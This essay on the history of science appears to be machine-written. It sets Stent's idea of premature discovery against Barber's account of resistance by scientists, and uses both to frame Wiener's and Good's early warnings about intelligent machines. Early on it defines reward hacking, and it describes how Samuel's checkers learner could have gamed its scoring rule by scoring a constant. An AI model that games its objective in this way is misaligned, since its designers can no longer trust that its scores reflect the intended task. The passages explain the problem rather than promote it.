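# Premature discovery, scientists' resistance, and the early warnings about intelligent machines

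## What did Stent and Barber study, and what have Wiener and Good to do with it?

In 1972 the molecular biologist Gunther Stent called a discovery premature if no short chain of reasoning connects its implications to what scientists already accept. The sociologist Bernard Barber had described another reason for delay in 1961, which is that scientists who know of good findings oppose them. The best-known example of a delayed finding is Gregor Mendel's 1865 work on heredity, which biologists neglected for 35 years. Both explanations might also apply to two early warnings about intelligent machines, by Norbert Wiener in 1960 and I. J. Good in 1965.

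Wiener's case is the more puzzling. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* on 6 May 1960, Wiener (1960) warned that people who hand a task to a fast machine should be sure they have given it the purpose they really want. On 16 September, *Science* published a reply by Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer, who held that "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (reprinted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). McCarthy and Feigenbaum (1990), in *Arthur Samuel*, credit him with the best work of the 1950s and 1960s on making computers learn from experience, and Wiener's main example of a learning machine was the kind of checkers program that Samuel had written at IBM. Yet Wiener's central point is now common knowledge in Samuel's field. One common form of the problem is called reward hacking, in which a system scores well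 on the quantity its designers told it to maximize, but in a way they did not want.

### The four authors

Gunther Stent (1924–2008) spent his childhood in a suburb of Berlin, in a Jewish family whose life the Nazis upended when he was nine. Barondes (2011), in *Gunther S. Stent*, describes a career that moved from physical chemistry to molecular biology, then neuroscience, and finally philosophy. In *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery* (1972), Stent traces his idea of prematurity to a microbiologist's complaint about his published history of molecular genetics. The history had left out Oswald Avery, whose 1944 experiments identified DNA as the hereditary material. Stent conceded the omission but denied that the field had grown from Avery's proof, because for years geneticists could do little with it.

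Bernard Barber (1918–2006) studied at Harvard, where his tutor was Robert Merton, the founding figure of the sociology of science, and later taught at Barnard College and Columbia. His 1952 book, *Science and the Social Order*, was the first general work on the subject by a trained sociologist, according to an assessment by I. Bernard Cohen that Garfield (1992) printed in *Science Historian I.B. Cohen Reviews Social Studies of Science*. Barber's 1961 article, *Resistance by Scientists to Scientific Discovery*, dealt with opposition from inside science. Opposition from churches and ideologies had already been widely studied.

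Norbert Wiener (1894–1964) was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Markoff (2013) counts him among the few people in the 1940s who foresaw how much computers and robots would matter, for good and ill. His book *Cybernetics* (1948) named the study of control and communication in living things and machines. Its main idea is feedback, in which a system measures how far it is from its target and uses the error to correct its course. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, gives the example of a torpedo that follows a ship. In Wiener's view, the torpedo does essentially the same thing as a person making a deliberate movement. Somebody has to choose the target for a machine that works this way.

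I. J. Good (1916–2009) was a British mathematician who broke German ciphers alongside Alan Turing during the Second World War and later became a leading statistician. His 1965 essay, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, describes a machine that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Such a machine could design better machines, and Good used the term "intelligence explosion" for the rapid growth in ability that would follow.

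Stent and Barber wrote about scientific findings, so their theories don't necessarily apply to Wiener and Good, who wrote mostly about machines that nobody had yet built.

### Accepted knowledge, neglect and resistance

Stent used the term "canonical knowledge" for what a discovery has to connect with, meaning whatever researchers in a field generally accept at a given time. Hook added the words "in a field" to Stent's definition in *Scientific Dissent* (2021), which matters because microbiologists may accept something that geneticists have no means of judging.

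Canonical knowledge can also be false. In *Postmature scientific discovery?* (1986), an article on discoveries that came later than they could have, the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg describe how bacteriologists came to take it for granted that bacteria reproduce only by splitting in two. In 1875 the botanist Ferdinand Cohn classified all bacteria as Schizomycetes, or "fission fungi", so anyone who used the name repeated the doctrine. It held until 1946, when Lederberg and Edward Tatum observed bacteria exchanging genes. For some seventy years, a correct claim that bacteria have a form of sex would have contradicted canonical knowledge. Canonical knowledge is only what a group of people believes at a given time, so a claim with no connection to it in 1960 may have several by 2020, even if the claim itself hasn't changed.

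Scientists neglect a claim when they leave it unread or unused without opposing it, as happened to Mendel, and resist it when they know of it and oppose it. Between 1914 and 1916, Michael Polanyi, a chemist who later turned to philosophy, met resistance when he published a theory of how gases stick to solid surfaces. The theory was sound, but by Stent's account the leading authorities thought it ridiculous, and Polanyi believed he would have lost his career if he had kept defending it without also publishing more palatable work.

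Stent counted both Mendel and Polanyi as premature, which suggests that prematurity and resistance are not rival explanations. A claim is premature if no short chain of reasoning connects it to what the field accepts. Resistance is how scientists behave toward a claim. They may resist a claim because they see no such chain, but they may also resist one that has a clear connection because it threatens their theories or their standing. Zuckerman and Lederberg use "premature" more loosely than Stent did, to cover work that went unnoticed because its author or journal was obscure. Stent's narrower sense is the one worth testing, because nearly any late success fits the looser one, which therefore explains little.

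Wiener's article appeared in *Science*, about as prominent a journal as an American scientist could find, and one of the people best placed to judge it replied within nineteen weeks. It was therefore not simply neglected in its first months, though the wider field may or may not have neglected it later.

### A young field and a program that learned

Artificial intelligence had been a named field for about five years when Wiener's article came out. In 1955 John McCarthy and three colleagues proposed a summer workshop, held at Dartmouth College the next year, and gave the field its name and aims. Two of those aims, as quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence*, were to get machines to form abstractions and concepts and to solve "kinds of problems now reserved for humans".

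Most programs of the time carried out a procedure that a programmer had spelled out in full. A program that learns also adjusts some of its own settings from experience, so its later behavior depends on numbers that nobody typed in. In his 1959 paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel wanted such programs mainly to save the slow, expensive labor of specifying every detail by hand. He saw two ways to build them. One was to train a randomly connected network, something like a crude nervous system, by reward and punishment. The large AI systems of the 2020s descend from this approach. The other was to write a highly organized program that could learn only certain things, which Samuel chose because the computers of the day could run it.

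A learning program's objective is the quantity its designers build or train it to maximize. Designers often cannot measure what they want directly, so they use a proxy objective, a measurable substitute that omits part of what they want.

Samuel had worked on checkers since the late 1940s, for some years in his spare time. In 1955 he finished the first version that learned, and he showed it on television on 24 February 1956. McCarthy and Feigenbaum report that when Samuel was about to demonstrate the original program, IBM's founder predicted that the demonstration would raise the company's share price by 15 points, and that it did.

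### How the checkers program worked

The program looked only a few moves ahead, because it could not work out every possible game. Samuel estimated that a complete search would involve about 10⁴⁰ move choices and take 10²¹ centuries, even at three choices per billionth of a second. From the current position, the program generated every legal move, then every legal reply, and so on, normally to a depth of three moves. If a capture or an exchange was pending at that point, it searched further, up to a limit of twenty moves, because a score taken halfway through an exchange means little. A turn usually took about thirty seconds.

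At the end of each line of play the program scored the position with a weighted sum:

score = piece advantage + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₆f₁₆

Each f is a feature of the board, such as freedom of movement, measured as the difference between the two sides. Each w is a weight that sets how much the feature counts. Piece advantage compares the two sides' material, counting a king as one and a half ordinary pieces. The program then worked backward from the scored positions, assuming that the opponent would always choose the move that was worst for the machine and that the machine would always choose the best. It played the move with the best resulting score.

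Samuel tried two methods of learning. The simpler was rote learning, in which the program stored positions it had encountered, with their scores, and looked them up later. By 1959 it had stored about 53,000 positions on magnetic tape. With this method the program played openings well, and Samuel rated it a better-than-average novice.

The more important method changed the weights. After each move the program compared the score it had given the position one turn earlier with the score it now got by looking ahead from the new position. The look-ahead score rests on more information, so a gap between the two suggests that the earlier estimate was off. Suppose the pieces are level, freedom of movement stands at +3 with a weight of 4, and control of the center stands at −1 with a weight of 2. The score is 12 − 2 = 10. If looking ahead one turn later gives 16, the first estimate was too low. Freedom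 of movement, which had pushed the score up, deserved more weight, and control of the center deserved less. Samuel's program kept a running record of how often each feature had pushed the score in the right direction, and it reset the weights from that record rather than from any single gap. The most reliable feature got the largest weight. The program had 38 features and used 16 at a time. Those that kept ranking last went to the back of a reserve list, and others took their place.

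To get enough practice, the program played against itself, as two players that Samuel called Alpha and Beta. Alpha revised its weights after every move, while Beta kept its weights fixed for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta copied Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, a crude but effective way to get it improving again when it was stuck.

Alpha was erratic in the first 28 games, winning 16 and losing 12. One cause was that when the opponent played badly, the program treated the lucky improvement in its position as proof that its weights had been wrong. Samuel made it react less strongly to such improvements, among other fixes, and in the next series Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6. People who played against the program in the first series had found it "tricky but beatable" after about twenty games and better than average by the end. But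 after 28 games it still could not win an ending with two kings against one in a double corner. Wiener also reported that such machines were clumsy at finishing off a game, and attributed this to their using one strategy throughout.

Samuel said the program needed 8 or 10 hours of machine play to become a better player than he was. Wiener gave 10 to 20 hours. Neither man explained his number, but the difference matters little, since on either figure the program surpassed Samuel in about a day. Samuel was perhaps not a hard opponent to beat in 1959. According to McCarthy and Feigenbaum, the program beat a stronger one in 1961, the Connecticut state champion, who was then ranked fourth in the country.

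Samuel fixed the piece-advantage term himself, making it the one number the program could not change. He described it as, in effect, one of the instructions that define the machine's task. With its sign reversed, he wrote, the program would play "give-away" checkers, trying to lose its pieces, and learning would only make it better at that. A footnote gives a second reason for fixing the term. The learning rule rewarded scores that agreed with later scores, so a program could achieve perfect agreement without learning anything about checkers by scoring something that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board. Requiring the program to count pieces prevented this.

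Wiener and Samuel therefore drew on much the same facts. Both knew of a program that learned, soon played better than the man who wrote it, and pursued the goal its designer had set. Wiener concluded that the makers of such machines cannot completely control them, while Samuel concluded that the machines have no intentions except the programmer's. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (Samuel, 1981), he still thought Wiener's fears "largely unjustified".

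Stent and Barber each suggest an explanation for this. If Stent's applies, no short series of steps led from what researchers accepted in the 1960s to Wiener's conclusion or Good's, and people in the field had no way to use either. If Barber's applies, the steps were available, but researchers rejected the warnings for other reasons. Either way, the connections now exist for at least part of what Wiener and Good said. A second question is which theorems, experiments and models supplied them.

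## How does Stent's test for a premature discovery work, and does it hold up?

People often explain a neglected discovery by saying that it was ahead of its time. Stent recognized that this explanation can be empty. If "ahead of its time" only means that scientists failed to appreciate the discovery, it can't explain why they failed. Stent wanted a criterion that anyone could apply without looking at how scientists had reacted. In 1972 he therefore defined a discovery as premature if its implications cannot be connected to canonical knowledge "by a series of simple logical steps".

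Stent agreed that scientists might also neglect a discovery for other reasons, such as its author's shyness. So his claim that prematurity caused a particular delay could be false, which means it isn't a tautology. The idea also yields a prediction, although Stent didn't put it this way. If a missing connection caused the delay, scientists should take up the discovery soon after someone supplies the connection.

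Stent also used structuralism to explain why an unconnected result goes unappreciated. According to structuralism, the mind never receives raw data. It converts them step by step into patterns, losing information each time, and data that fit no existing pattern remain meaningless. Stent's test does not require a claim this strong, and several of Avery's readers understood very well what he was suggesting.

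### Avery and the uniform molecule

In 1928 the English bacteriologist Fred Griffith injected mice with a mixture of live, harmless pneumonia bacteria and dead, dangerous ones. The mice died, and Griffith found live bacteria of the dangerous type in their blood. Something from the dead cells had transformed the living ones. Avery's laboratory at the Rockefeller Institute in New York worked on and off for about sixteen years to find out what it was.

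*The Chemical Characterization of the Gene* (Stegenga, 2011) describes the evidence Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty published in 1944. The active substance contained carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen and phosphorus in nearly the proportions expected of DNA. Enzymes that break down proteins or RNA had no effect on it, while an enzyme that breaks down DNA inactivated it. Chemical tests were positive for DNA and negative for protein.

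To get from there to the conclusion that genes consist of DNA, a geneticist needed roughly these steps:

1. An extract from one strain of bacteria changes the heredity of another.
2. The active substance in the extract is DNA.
3. DNA from different strains must therefore differ in some way that fixes their traits.
4. What holds for this trait in this microbe holds for genes in general.

In 1944 the third step looked impossible. DNA contains four kinds of building block, called nucleotides. Avery's Rockefeller colleague Phoebus Levene had proposed that the four occur in equal amounts and in a fixed order, an idea chemists called the tetranucleotide hypothesis. Until well into the 1930s most chemists thought the molecule was a single set of four. When they realized it was thousands of times larger, many assumed the same set repeated along its length.

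A chain like that can vary only in length. If the nucleotides can come in any order, a stretch of ten can take 4¹⁰ forms, just over a million. Biologists already knew that proteins vary enormously, so they thought the protein in chromosomes carried heredity and DNA had some structural role. Max Delbrück, a physicist who had turned to biology, called DNA "so stupid a substance", according to Works in Progress' *How we learned what genes are made of*.

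The fourth step had a gap as well, because many geneticists doubted that bacteria had genes at all.

Avery and his colleagues saw the problem at step three. They wrote that if their results held up, nucleic acids must have a biological specificity "the chemical basis of which is as yet undetermined".

Stent cited a symposium held in 1950 for the fiftieth anniversary of genetics as evidence that geneticists could do little with Avery's discovery. Of 20 essayists, he wrote, only one gave it more than a passing reference, and that one doubted whether the DNA was pure. Hermann Muller, the leading theorist of the gene, contributed an essay on its nature that mentioned neither Avery nor DNA. Glass (1974), in *The Long Neglect of Genetic Discoveries and the Criterion of Prematurity*, quotes a version of Stent's count that has 26 essays and lists two brief mentions. One was by George Beadle, who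 wrote that Avery's work had opened a chapter in genetics that "promises to be among the most exciting". Beadle's two sentences on the work illustrate Stent's point, since he knew and admired it but did not build anything on it in his essay.

Scientists supplied the missing steps over the next few years. By 1950 Erwin Chargaff, a biochemist at Columbia University, had shown that DNA could vary after all. Its four nucleotides do not occur in equal amounts, and their proportions differ from species to species.

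Then in 1952 Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase experimented on phages, viruses that infect bacteria and consist of little more than protein and DNA. They labeled the protein with radioactive sulfur and the DNA with radioactive phosphorus, let the phages attach to bacteria, and put the mixture in a blender. *Independent functions of viral protein and nucleic acid in growth of bacteriophage* (1952) reports that the blender stripped off 75 percent of the sulfur but only 15 percent of the phosphorus, which meant that most of the DNA had entered the bacteria while most of the protein had stayed outside. The infected cells still produced new phages, which contained less than 1 percent of their parents' sulfur and at least 30 percent of the phosphorus.

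According to Stent, the effect was immediate. Within months biologists were speculating about a genetic code, and James Watson and Francis Crick set out to find the structure of DNA. If Stent was right, the case supports the prediction.

### Was Avery's discovery really premature?

Historians have disputed much of this story, but some of the evidence they cite is consistent with Stent's account. Stegenga counts more than 300 citations of Avery's paper between 1945 and 1954, which shows that the paper was known. Stent had already said explicitly that geneticists noticed it.

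Glass has a better objection. In 1946 he heard Avery's group present a follow-up paper at a symposium at Cold Spring Harbor, the Long Island laboratory where phage genetics began, and he remembered great interest and wide discussion. The geneticists there found the case for DNA very strong but suspended judgment, because a single protein gene left in the extract as an impurity would have been enough to transform the bacteria. Over the next five years researchers purified the extract further, transferred a second trait (penicillin resistance) and found the same effect in other bacteria.

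Glass thought this was rapid progress for a small field just after a war. In his view, geneticists held back mainly because they were unsure whether the result was general. He accepted Stent's test but didn't think it fitted Avery. He thought it did fit Mendel, as well as Friedrich Miescher, who discovered DNA in 1869, and Archibald Garrod, who traced inherited disorders to missing enzymes.

The worry about impurities was reasonable. According to Stegenga, the available tests could have missed up to 5 percent protein, and even a sample of 99.99 percent purity could have contained millions of protein particles. But he also points out that Hershey and Chase's experiment had the same weakness, since some protein could have entered the cells undetected with the DNA. In their summary, Hershey and Chase concluded only that "The DNA has some function" and warned against further chemical inferences.

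According to the National Library of Medicine's *After the Discovery*, Hershey and Chase's 1952 experiment was less carefully conceived and executed than Avery's, yet many scientists took it as the final confirmation. If impurity had been the only obstacle to accepting Avery's result in 1944, it should have been an obstacle in 1952 too. Between the two experiments, Chargaff had disproved the belief that made protein look like the only candidate. This is probably the best evidence for Stent's explanation, although it comes from historians who think he got the case wrong.

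The comparison is imperfect because by 1952 biologists had two different methods pointing to DNA, and agreement between independent methods is stronger evidence than either result alone. Cobb (2016), in *A Speculative History of DNA*, also finds no single moment when scientists realized what genes consist of. Some found Avery's work decisive, others Hershey and Chase's or the double helix. Hershey himself argued in 1953 that DNA was probably not the only carrier of heredity, and as late as 1961 an author in *Nature* allowed that genes might be proteins. The "immediate and dramatic" impact that Stent described was limited to some molecular biologists.

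Stent's claim that geneticists could not build on Avery's discovery is the weakest part of his account, because the connecting results came from scientists whom Avery's paper had influenced. Chargaff called the paper the decisive influence in turning his laboratory over almost completely to nucleic acids. He said so long afterward, but he started the work right after the paper came out. Lederberg, at 19, wrote in his diary of the "excruciating pleasure" of reading it, as quoted in *Nobel Avery Snub*. Zuckerman and Lederberg add that the paper sharpened his interest in how bacteria reproduce, and his experiments with Tatum then showed that bacteria have genes. Hershey, according to Cobb, did the blender experiment partly because Avery's results interested him. Russell (1988), in *Oswald Avery and the Origin of Molecular Biology*, also reports that several researchers quickly worked the finding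 into their own research.

So the gap existed in 1944, but a few people treated it as a research problem and closed it within eight years. A premature discovery can be useful to someone who asks which accepted belief would have to be false for the discovery to be true.

### Mendel, Polanyi and what happens once the gap closes

Mendel's case is simpler. In 1865 biologists knew of nothing in anatomy or physiology that corresponded to separate hereditary units, and they were not used to statistical arguments. By 1900 microscopists had watched chromosomes divide, and statistics had become common in biology.

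Glass again points to generality. The journal that published Mendel's work circulated quite widely, and at least two botanists cited him before 1900. But plant breeders of the time cared about crosses between species because they wanted to know how species originate, and simple ratios in garden peas seemed to have little to do with that question. When three botanists confirmed Mendel's results in 1900, they could show that the ratios held for many traits in a number of plants.

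Polanyi's theory of how gases stick to solids fits Stent's definition well but fits the prediction badly. When Polanyi published it, scientists had just discovered that electrical forces play a large part in holding matter together. They inferred that gases must also stick to solids by electrical attraction, which contradicted Polanyi's assumption that the surface attracts each gas molecule regardless of the others around it. A quantum theory of the forces between molecules removed the conflict in the 1930s, but scientists didn't rediscover Polanyi's theory until the 1950s.

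For about twenty years, the connection was available and nobody used it. Stent argues that the authorities had dismissed the theory so thoroughly that it was classed with crackpot ideas. That is plausible, but it means that a missing step can explain how a delay began without explaining how long it lasted. The case is also open to dispute in other ways. In a chapter of Hook's *Prematurity in Scientific Discovery* (2002), a collection of responses to Stent, the historian Mary Jo Nye asks how premature the theory was.

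### Judging claims before anyone knows whether they are true

Stent believed that scientists could also use his test to judge whether a current claim is premature. He called this here-and-now prematurity, and his main example was memory transfer. From about 1960, some experimental psychologists reported that they had trained an animal, made an extract from its tissues, and given the extract by injection or feeding to an untrained animal, which then showed signs of having learned the task. They proposed that DNA, RNA or protein stores memories.

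Other researchers had trouble repeating the results. Stent was struck that few neurophysiologists had tried, although a real case of memory transfer would have been very important. He thought they were right not to try, because nothing known about the brain suggested how it could store an experience in a molecule or retrieve it.

His other example was extrasensory perception, or ESP. In the summer of 1948 Stent heard two biologists quarrel about it at Cold Spring Harbor. Richard Roberts wanted to use beams of molecules to test whether a mind could disturb random events. Salvador Luria thought it unworthy of a scientist even to discuss such rubbish. Stent thought for years that both had a point. He changed his mind after reading a review by C. West Churchman, a colleague at Berkeley, who argued that without a hypothesis of how ESP might work, nobody can tell whether a set of observations requires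 ESP or has another explanation. Stent concluded that Roberts would have been ill-advised to go ahead, because any positive result would have been premature and no one could have appreciated it.

Neither example was an established discovery, and Stent allowed that the memory results might simply be untrue. A claim's lack of connections therefore doesn't show that it is true, and most unconnected claims are presumably wrong. Hook deals with this by applying the definition to a "claim or hypothesis" instead of a discovery, which is clearly better. His wording also settles most of the disagreement with Zuckerman and Lederberg, who hold that people can recognize prematurity only in retrospect. Researchers can judge today whether a claim has a connection to what they accept, even if they have to wait to learn whether it was a discovery. In Hook's 2002 collection, the historian Nathaniel Comfort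 discusses the geneticist Barbara McClintock's theory of "controlling elements" in maize under a title that offers two possibilities, "Premature Discovery or Stillborn Theory", which would look alike before the later evidence is in.

Polanyi thought it was reasonable to set such claims aside, even though some of them are true, and that what happened to his own theory could not have been avoided. He argued that scientists need a shared view of the nature of things to work together. They must presume that evidence against this view is mistaken, even when they can't say what is wrong with it, and hope that it will prove false or irrelevant. Otherwise, journals would fill up with the work of "cranks, frauds and bunglers". Polanyi accepted that scientific opinion would sometimes suppress good work for a time, but he wrote, in a passage that Hook quotes, that "these risks have to be taken".

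Stent's argument resembles Polanyi's, but Polanyi's reason for ignoring a claim is that it is probably false. Stent said that neurophysiologists had no reason to check the memory experiments even if the results were true, because they could not have connected the results to anything. Polanyi's reason is better. The history of DNA counts against Stent's, since Chargaff learned a great deal from a finding that did not fit what chemists believed.

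Scientists don't always follow either man's advice. When the electrochemist Martin Fleischmann announced in 1989 that he had produced nuclear reactions at ordinary temperatures, the claim conflicted with accepted physics, but many laboratories tried to reproduce it anyway, apparently because it offered the prospect of very cheap energy. Hook notes that virtually all of them failed. He still sides with Polanyi on the whole. He defends the early skepticism toward Ida Noddack's 1934 suggestion of nuclear fission and toward the later proposal that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, although both were correct.

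### Whose knowledge, and how simple a step?

Hook's phrase "in a field" is useful because, by his account, the reception of Avery's paper varied by discipline. Microbiologists soon reported the same effect in other bacteria. Protein chemists, especially Mirsky, objected that protein might have contaminated the extract. Most geneticists worked on higher organisms and didn't know enough biochemistry to judge that dispute, so they neither accepted nor rejected the claim and continued with other work. The paper was premature for these geneticists, but hardly for the microbiologists.

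Even within one field, a historian has to infer what was canonical from textbooks, symposia and review articles, which may not agree. According to research that Stegenga cites, leading genetics textbooks still described genes as proteins, or as compounds of protein and nucleic acid, in the late 1950s and early 1960s. Judging by the textbooks, the idea that genes are made of DNA became canonical about ten years later than it did among the phage researchers at Cold Spring Harbor.

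Stent also never defined a "simple" step, and a step can look simple merely because somebody has since taken it. Cobb imagines a history in which Avery died in 1934. He suggests that biologists in that world might have discovered the double helix and still not realized that it carries information, because they would have assumed that its units repeat. No rule will set the number of steps allowed, but it helps to look for a gap that people at the time described in writing. Avery's paper passes easily, because he and his coauthors said what they could not explain. If only a later historian can see the gap, there is more reason to doubt that the discovery was premature.

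The word "connected" is also ambiguous. In 1944 a short chain of reasoning did connect accepted chemistry to Avery's claim, and it led to the conclusion that he was wrong. Stent evidently meant that scientists could not reconcile the claim with what they knew. But if any conflict with accepted belief were enough, the test would classify far too many discoveries as premature, as the case of bacterial mating shows.

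Zuckerman and Lederberg call that discovery "postmature". By their definition, scientists must have had the methods to make the discovery earlier, and must have been able to understand it and appreciate its implications. Zuckerman and Lederberg think the experiment was feasible in principle by 1908, when a researcher named Browning used drug resistance to tell bacterial strains apart, although he got a negative result with a different organism.

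The doctrine that bacteria reproduce only by splitting in two hindered the discovery of bacterial mating, and bacteriologists avoided experiments on variation because they attributed any variation to contamination. But if someone had demonstrated mating in the 1930s, geneticists would have understood it, since they knew what mating does in other organisms. They could not see how DNA, a molecule they thought uniform, could carry genetic information. So a claim that contradicts accepted belief is premature only if people in the field also can't say how it could be true.

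Calling a discovery postmature involves some guesswork, as Zuckerman and Lederberg admit, because it depends on what scientists would have done. Still, if they are right about bacterial mating, a discovery can arrive decades late with no missing step, so a long delay by itself is poor evidence that a claim was premature.

### A usable form of the test

The historian of science Stephen Brush, recommending the 2002 collection for Hook's publisher, remarked that its 22 contributors had not come to agree about prematurity. Some disagreement is hard to avoid when a sentence like "Avery's discovery was premature" leaves out most of what people need to check it. A checkable version names the claim, the field, the date and the missing step. An example is "In genetics in 1944, the claim that genes consist of DNA lacked any evidence that DNA differs from one organism to another."

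Changing any of these details can change the verdict. By 1952 Chargaff had supplied the evidence, so the same claim was no longer premature for lack of it. The narrower claim that DNA transforms pneumonia bacteria was probably not premature even in 1944, because chemists could test it with ordinary methods and argued about it in the usual way.

Naming the missing step also gives the person making the claim something to do. Hook advises anyone in this position to look for a connection between the claim and what the field already accepts or, if others cannot reproduce a result, to find out why. Someone else can also find the connection. Avery's laboratory published one sentence about what remained undetermined, and Chargaff, who had the methods, measured the composition of DNA across species.

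## Why do scientists resist new ideas, and how often does a good idea wait?

Polanyi's theory went unused for about twenty years after physicists had removed the main objection to it. A missing step can't explain that delay, but Barber's 1961 article suggests several other causes. Barber gathered historical cases in which scientists opposed a sound finding and sorted them by the cause of the opposition. He called some causes cultural, meaning the beliefs scientists bring to a new claim. Others are social and come from scientists' ranks, specialties and loyalties.

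### Barber's sources of resistance

The most obvious cultural source of resistance is the theory that scientists already hold. Mendel treated each trait as inherited separately, while most biologists of his time thought that an organism passes on its characteristics together. Views about method can have the same effect. The physicist Lord Kelvin resisted James Clerk Maxwell's electromagnetic theory of light because he could not make a mechanical model of it. Barber also counted scientists' religious beliefs as a source, drawing on the historian Charles Gillispie's study of British geology between 1790 and 1850. Many geologists of that period looked for evidence of God's providence in the rocks and disliked theories that left it out.

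The clearest example of a social source of resistance involves professional standing. Lord Rayleigh, a leading physicist, submitted a paper to the British Association for the Advancement of Science, and his name somehow went missing from it. The committee rejected the paper as the work of a crank, then found merit in it after learning who had written it. This is only an anecdote, but Stent's theory can't explain it, because the text, and so its distance from accepted physics, was the same both times.

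Scientists distrust people from outside their specialty. Many doctors resisted Louis Pasteur's germ theory of disease partly because he was a chemist. Scientific societies can also hold up a discovery. In 1845 John Waterston, a little-known engineer, sent the Royal Society a paper that anticipated much of the later theory of gases as moving molecules. A referee called it "nothing but nonsense", and it lay in the society's archives until Rayleigh found it more than forty years later. Barber, discussing rival schools of thought, quoted Darwin's defender Thomas Huxley, who considered authorities, disciples and schools the curse of science.

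Max Planck, the founder of quantum theory, wrote that a new scientific truth triumphs because "its opponents eventually die" and a new generation grows up with it. Barber agreed that older scientists often resist new ideas, but he did not think age itself was the cause. As scientists get older, they acquire theories, status, offices and followers, any of which can make them resist. Even so, Barber noted that older scientists are often among the keenest champions of new ideas.

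He thought some resistance was probably inevitable, but that there was less of it in science than elsewhere, because scientists value open-mindedness, can often test a claim, and compete with one another. He also warned that his cases did not show that scientists resist new ideas more often than they accept them.

### Where Barber and Stent part

Barber's list starts with existing theories, so it covers much of what Stent later called prematurity, and Mendel's case fits both accounts. But Barber also pointed out that botanists disliked mathematics and that Mendel was an obscure monk. Carl Nägeli, one of the leading botanists of the time, exchanged letters with him and was not impressed.

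The two accounts differ over who should object to a new claim and what should end the delay. If Stent is right, everyone in a field with the same knowledge should have the same difficulty with the claim, whatever their age or rank. They should say they can't see how it could be true, or ignore it, until somebody supplies the missing step. If Barber is right, the objections should come mostly from people with something to lose, such as the holders of a rival theory or the members of a specialty that an outsider has entered. They may object to the author or the method as much as to the claim. The delay can end without new evidence, once the author gains standing or the opponents lose theirs.

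Most delays end partly because the field learns more and partly because different people gain standing in it. The death of an important scientist is useful as a test because it changes who has standing without adding to what the field knows.

### Do old scientists block new ideas?

Planck's remark implies that scientists' ages should predict which of them accept a new theory. The philosopher of biology David Hull, with Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond, tested this in *Planck's Principle* (1978) by tracing whether 67 British scientists had accepted the evolution of species within about ten years of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859). Most had changed their minds by then. The holdouts were older on average, but age explained less than a tenth of the variation in acceptance.

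This counts against a hypothesis in *obstructions to new ideas*, a set of slides by the mathematician Stephen Smale. Smale suggests that a scientist's picture of the field matures by about the age of 30, much as a speaker's first language does, and that anything outside it then seems wrong. If the process were that regular, age should have predicted scientists' reception of Darwin much better than it did. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, note that researchers have found little support whenever they have tested the idea that older scientists are slower to accept revolutionary theories.

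The three economists suspected that established scientists might have more influence over ordinary research, where no single result settles anything, than over revolutions, since a theory as powerful as Darwin's is hard to ignore. To test this, they identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. The median age at death was 61.

For each of these stars, the economists took the papers the star had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life. They used an algorithm from PubMed, the US index of medical literature, to find the articles closest to each paper in subject. Each cluster counted as a subfield, for a total of 3,076. They compared these with 31,142 subfields around similar papers by stars who were still alive. For instance, Ira Herskowitz's 1998 paper on yeast in *Science* had ten matches from the same journal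 and year, including a study of the hepatitis C virus by Alan Perelson, who had earned his doctorate within a year of Herskowitz. If Herskowitz's subfield changed after his death in 2003 and Perelson's didn't, the death was a likely cause.

After a star scientist died, former collaborators published 20.7 percent less in the star's subfield than expected from the comparison group. Scientists who had never worked with the star published 8.6 percent more, and within five years their extra papers had made up for the collaborators' missing ones. The increase was largest for the most influential work. Azoulay and colleagues estimate that non-collaborators published about 38 percent more papers that ended up in the top 1 percent by citations, but no more that ended up in the bottom quarter. Most of the newcomers had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions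 but drew on research from outside it.

A star scientist's death doesn't make an outsider's idea any easier to connect to accepted biology. The increase that followed such deaths is therefore good evidence that, as Barber thought, a scientist's standing can hold back useful work even when no step in the reasoning is missing. It also supports his view of age. The increase came mainly from the subfields of stars who died relatively young, and the effect was small and uncertain for older stars. It was also much larger where the star had been especially accomplished. Eminence seems to have mattered more than the age at which Planck's opponents were supposed to give way.

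It is less clear how the stars kept outsiders away. Only three of the 452 had sat on a government funding panel in their last five years, and another three had edited a journal. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders mostly stayed away because they did not want to challenge a dominant figure. Close collaborators who sat on funding panels may have kept a subfield closed after the star's death, but the evidence for this consists of correlations within small groups.

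If that is right, much of what the economists measured isn't resistance in Barber's sense, because no one had made a claim for others to oppose. In a letter headed *resistance to scientific discovery*, Lederberg (2004) called resistance "indispensable" and said that peer review works pretty well. He thought its worst failing was probably this kind of loss, the "internalized dampening of ambition", in which scientists give up on an idea before anyone has rejected it.

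The newcomers in the study did not publish more in total. They moved into the star's subfield from other work, so science as a whole may have gained little. Their papers generally didn't overturn what the subfield believed. The economists caution against applying the result outside the life sciences, particularly to fields that need expensive equipment. *The Constraining Influence of the Revolutionary* argues more broadly that innovators who stay on after their first contribution frequently stifle progress, but it rests on four historical cases, chosen to make the thesis plausible.

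### How often does recognition come late?

Information scientists call a paper a "sleeping beauty" if it attracts little notice for years and then a great deal. Ke and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science*, looked for such papers among some 22 million, using a score that does not require anyone to decide in advance how long a sleep has to be. They plot a paper's citations per year and draw a straight line from the year of publication to the year in which citations peak. The score, which they call the beauty coefficient, adds up how far the paper fell below that line:

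B = sum over years t, up to the peak, of (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ)

Here cₜ is the number of citations in year t and ℓₜ is the height of the line in that year. Suppose a paper gets no citations for ten years and then peaks at 20 in year 10. The line rises by 2 a year, so the gaps are 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 18, and they add up to a B of 90. If the same peak comes after fifty years without citations, B is 490. B is zero for a paper whose citations climb steadily or peak in its first year.

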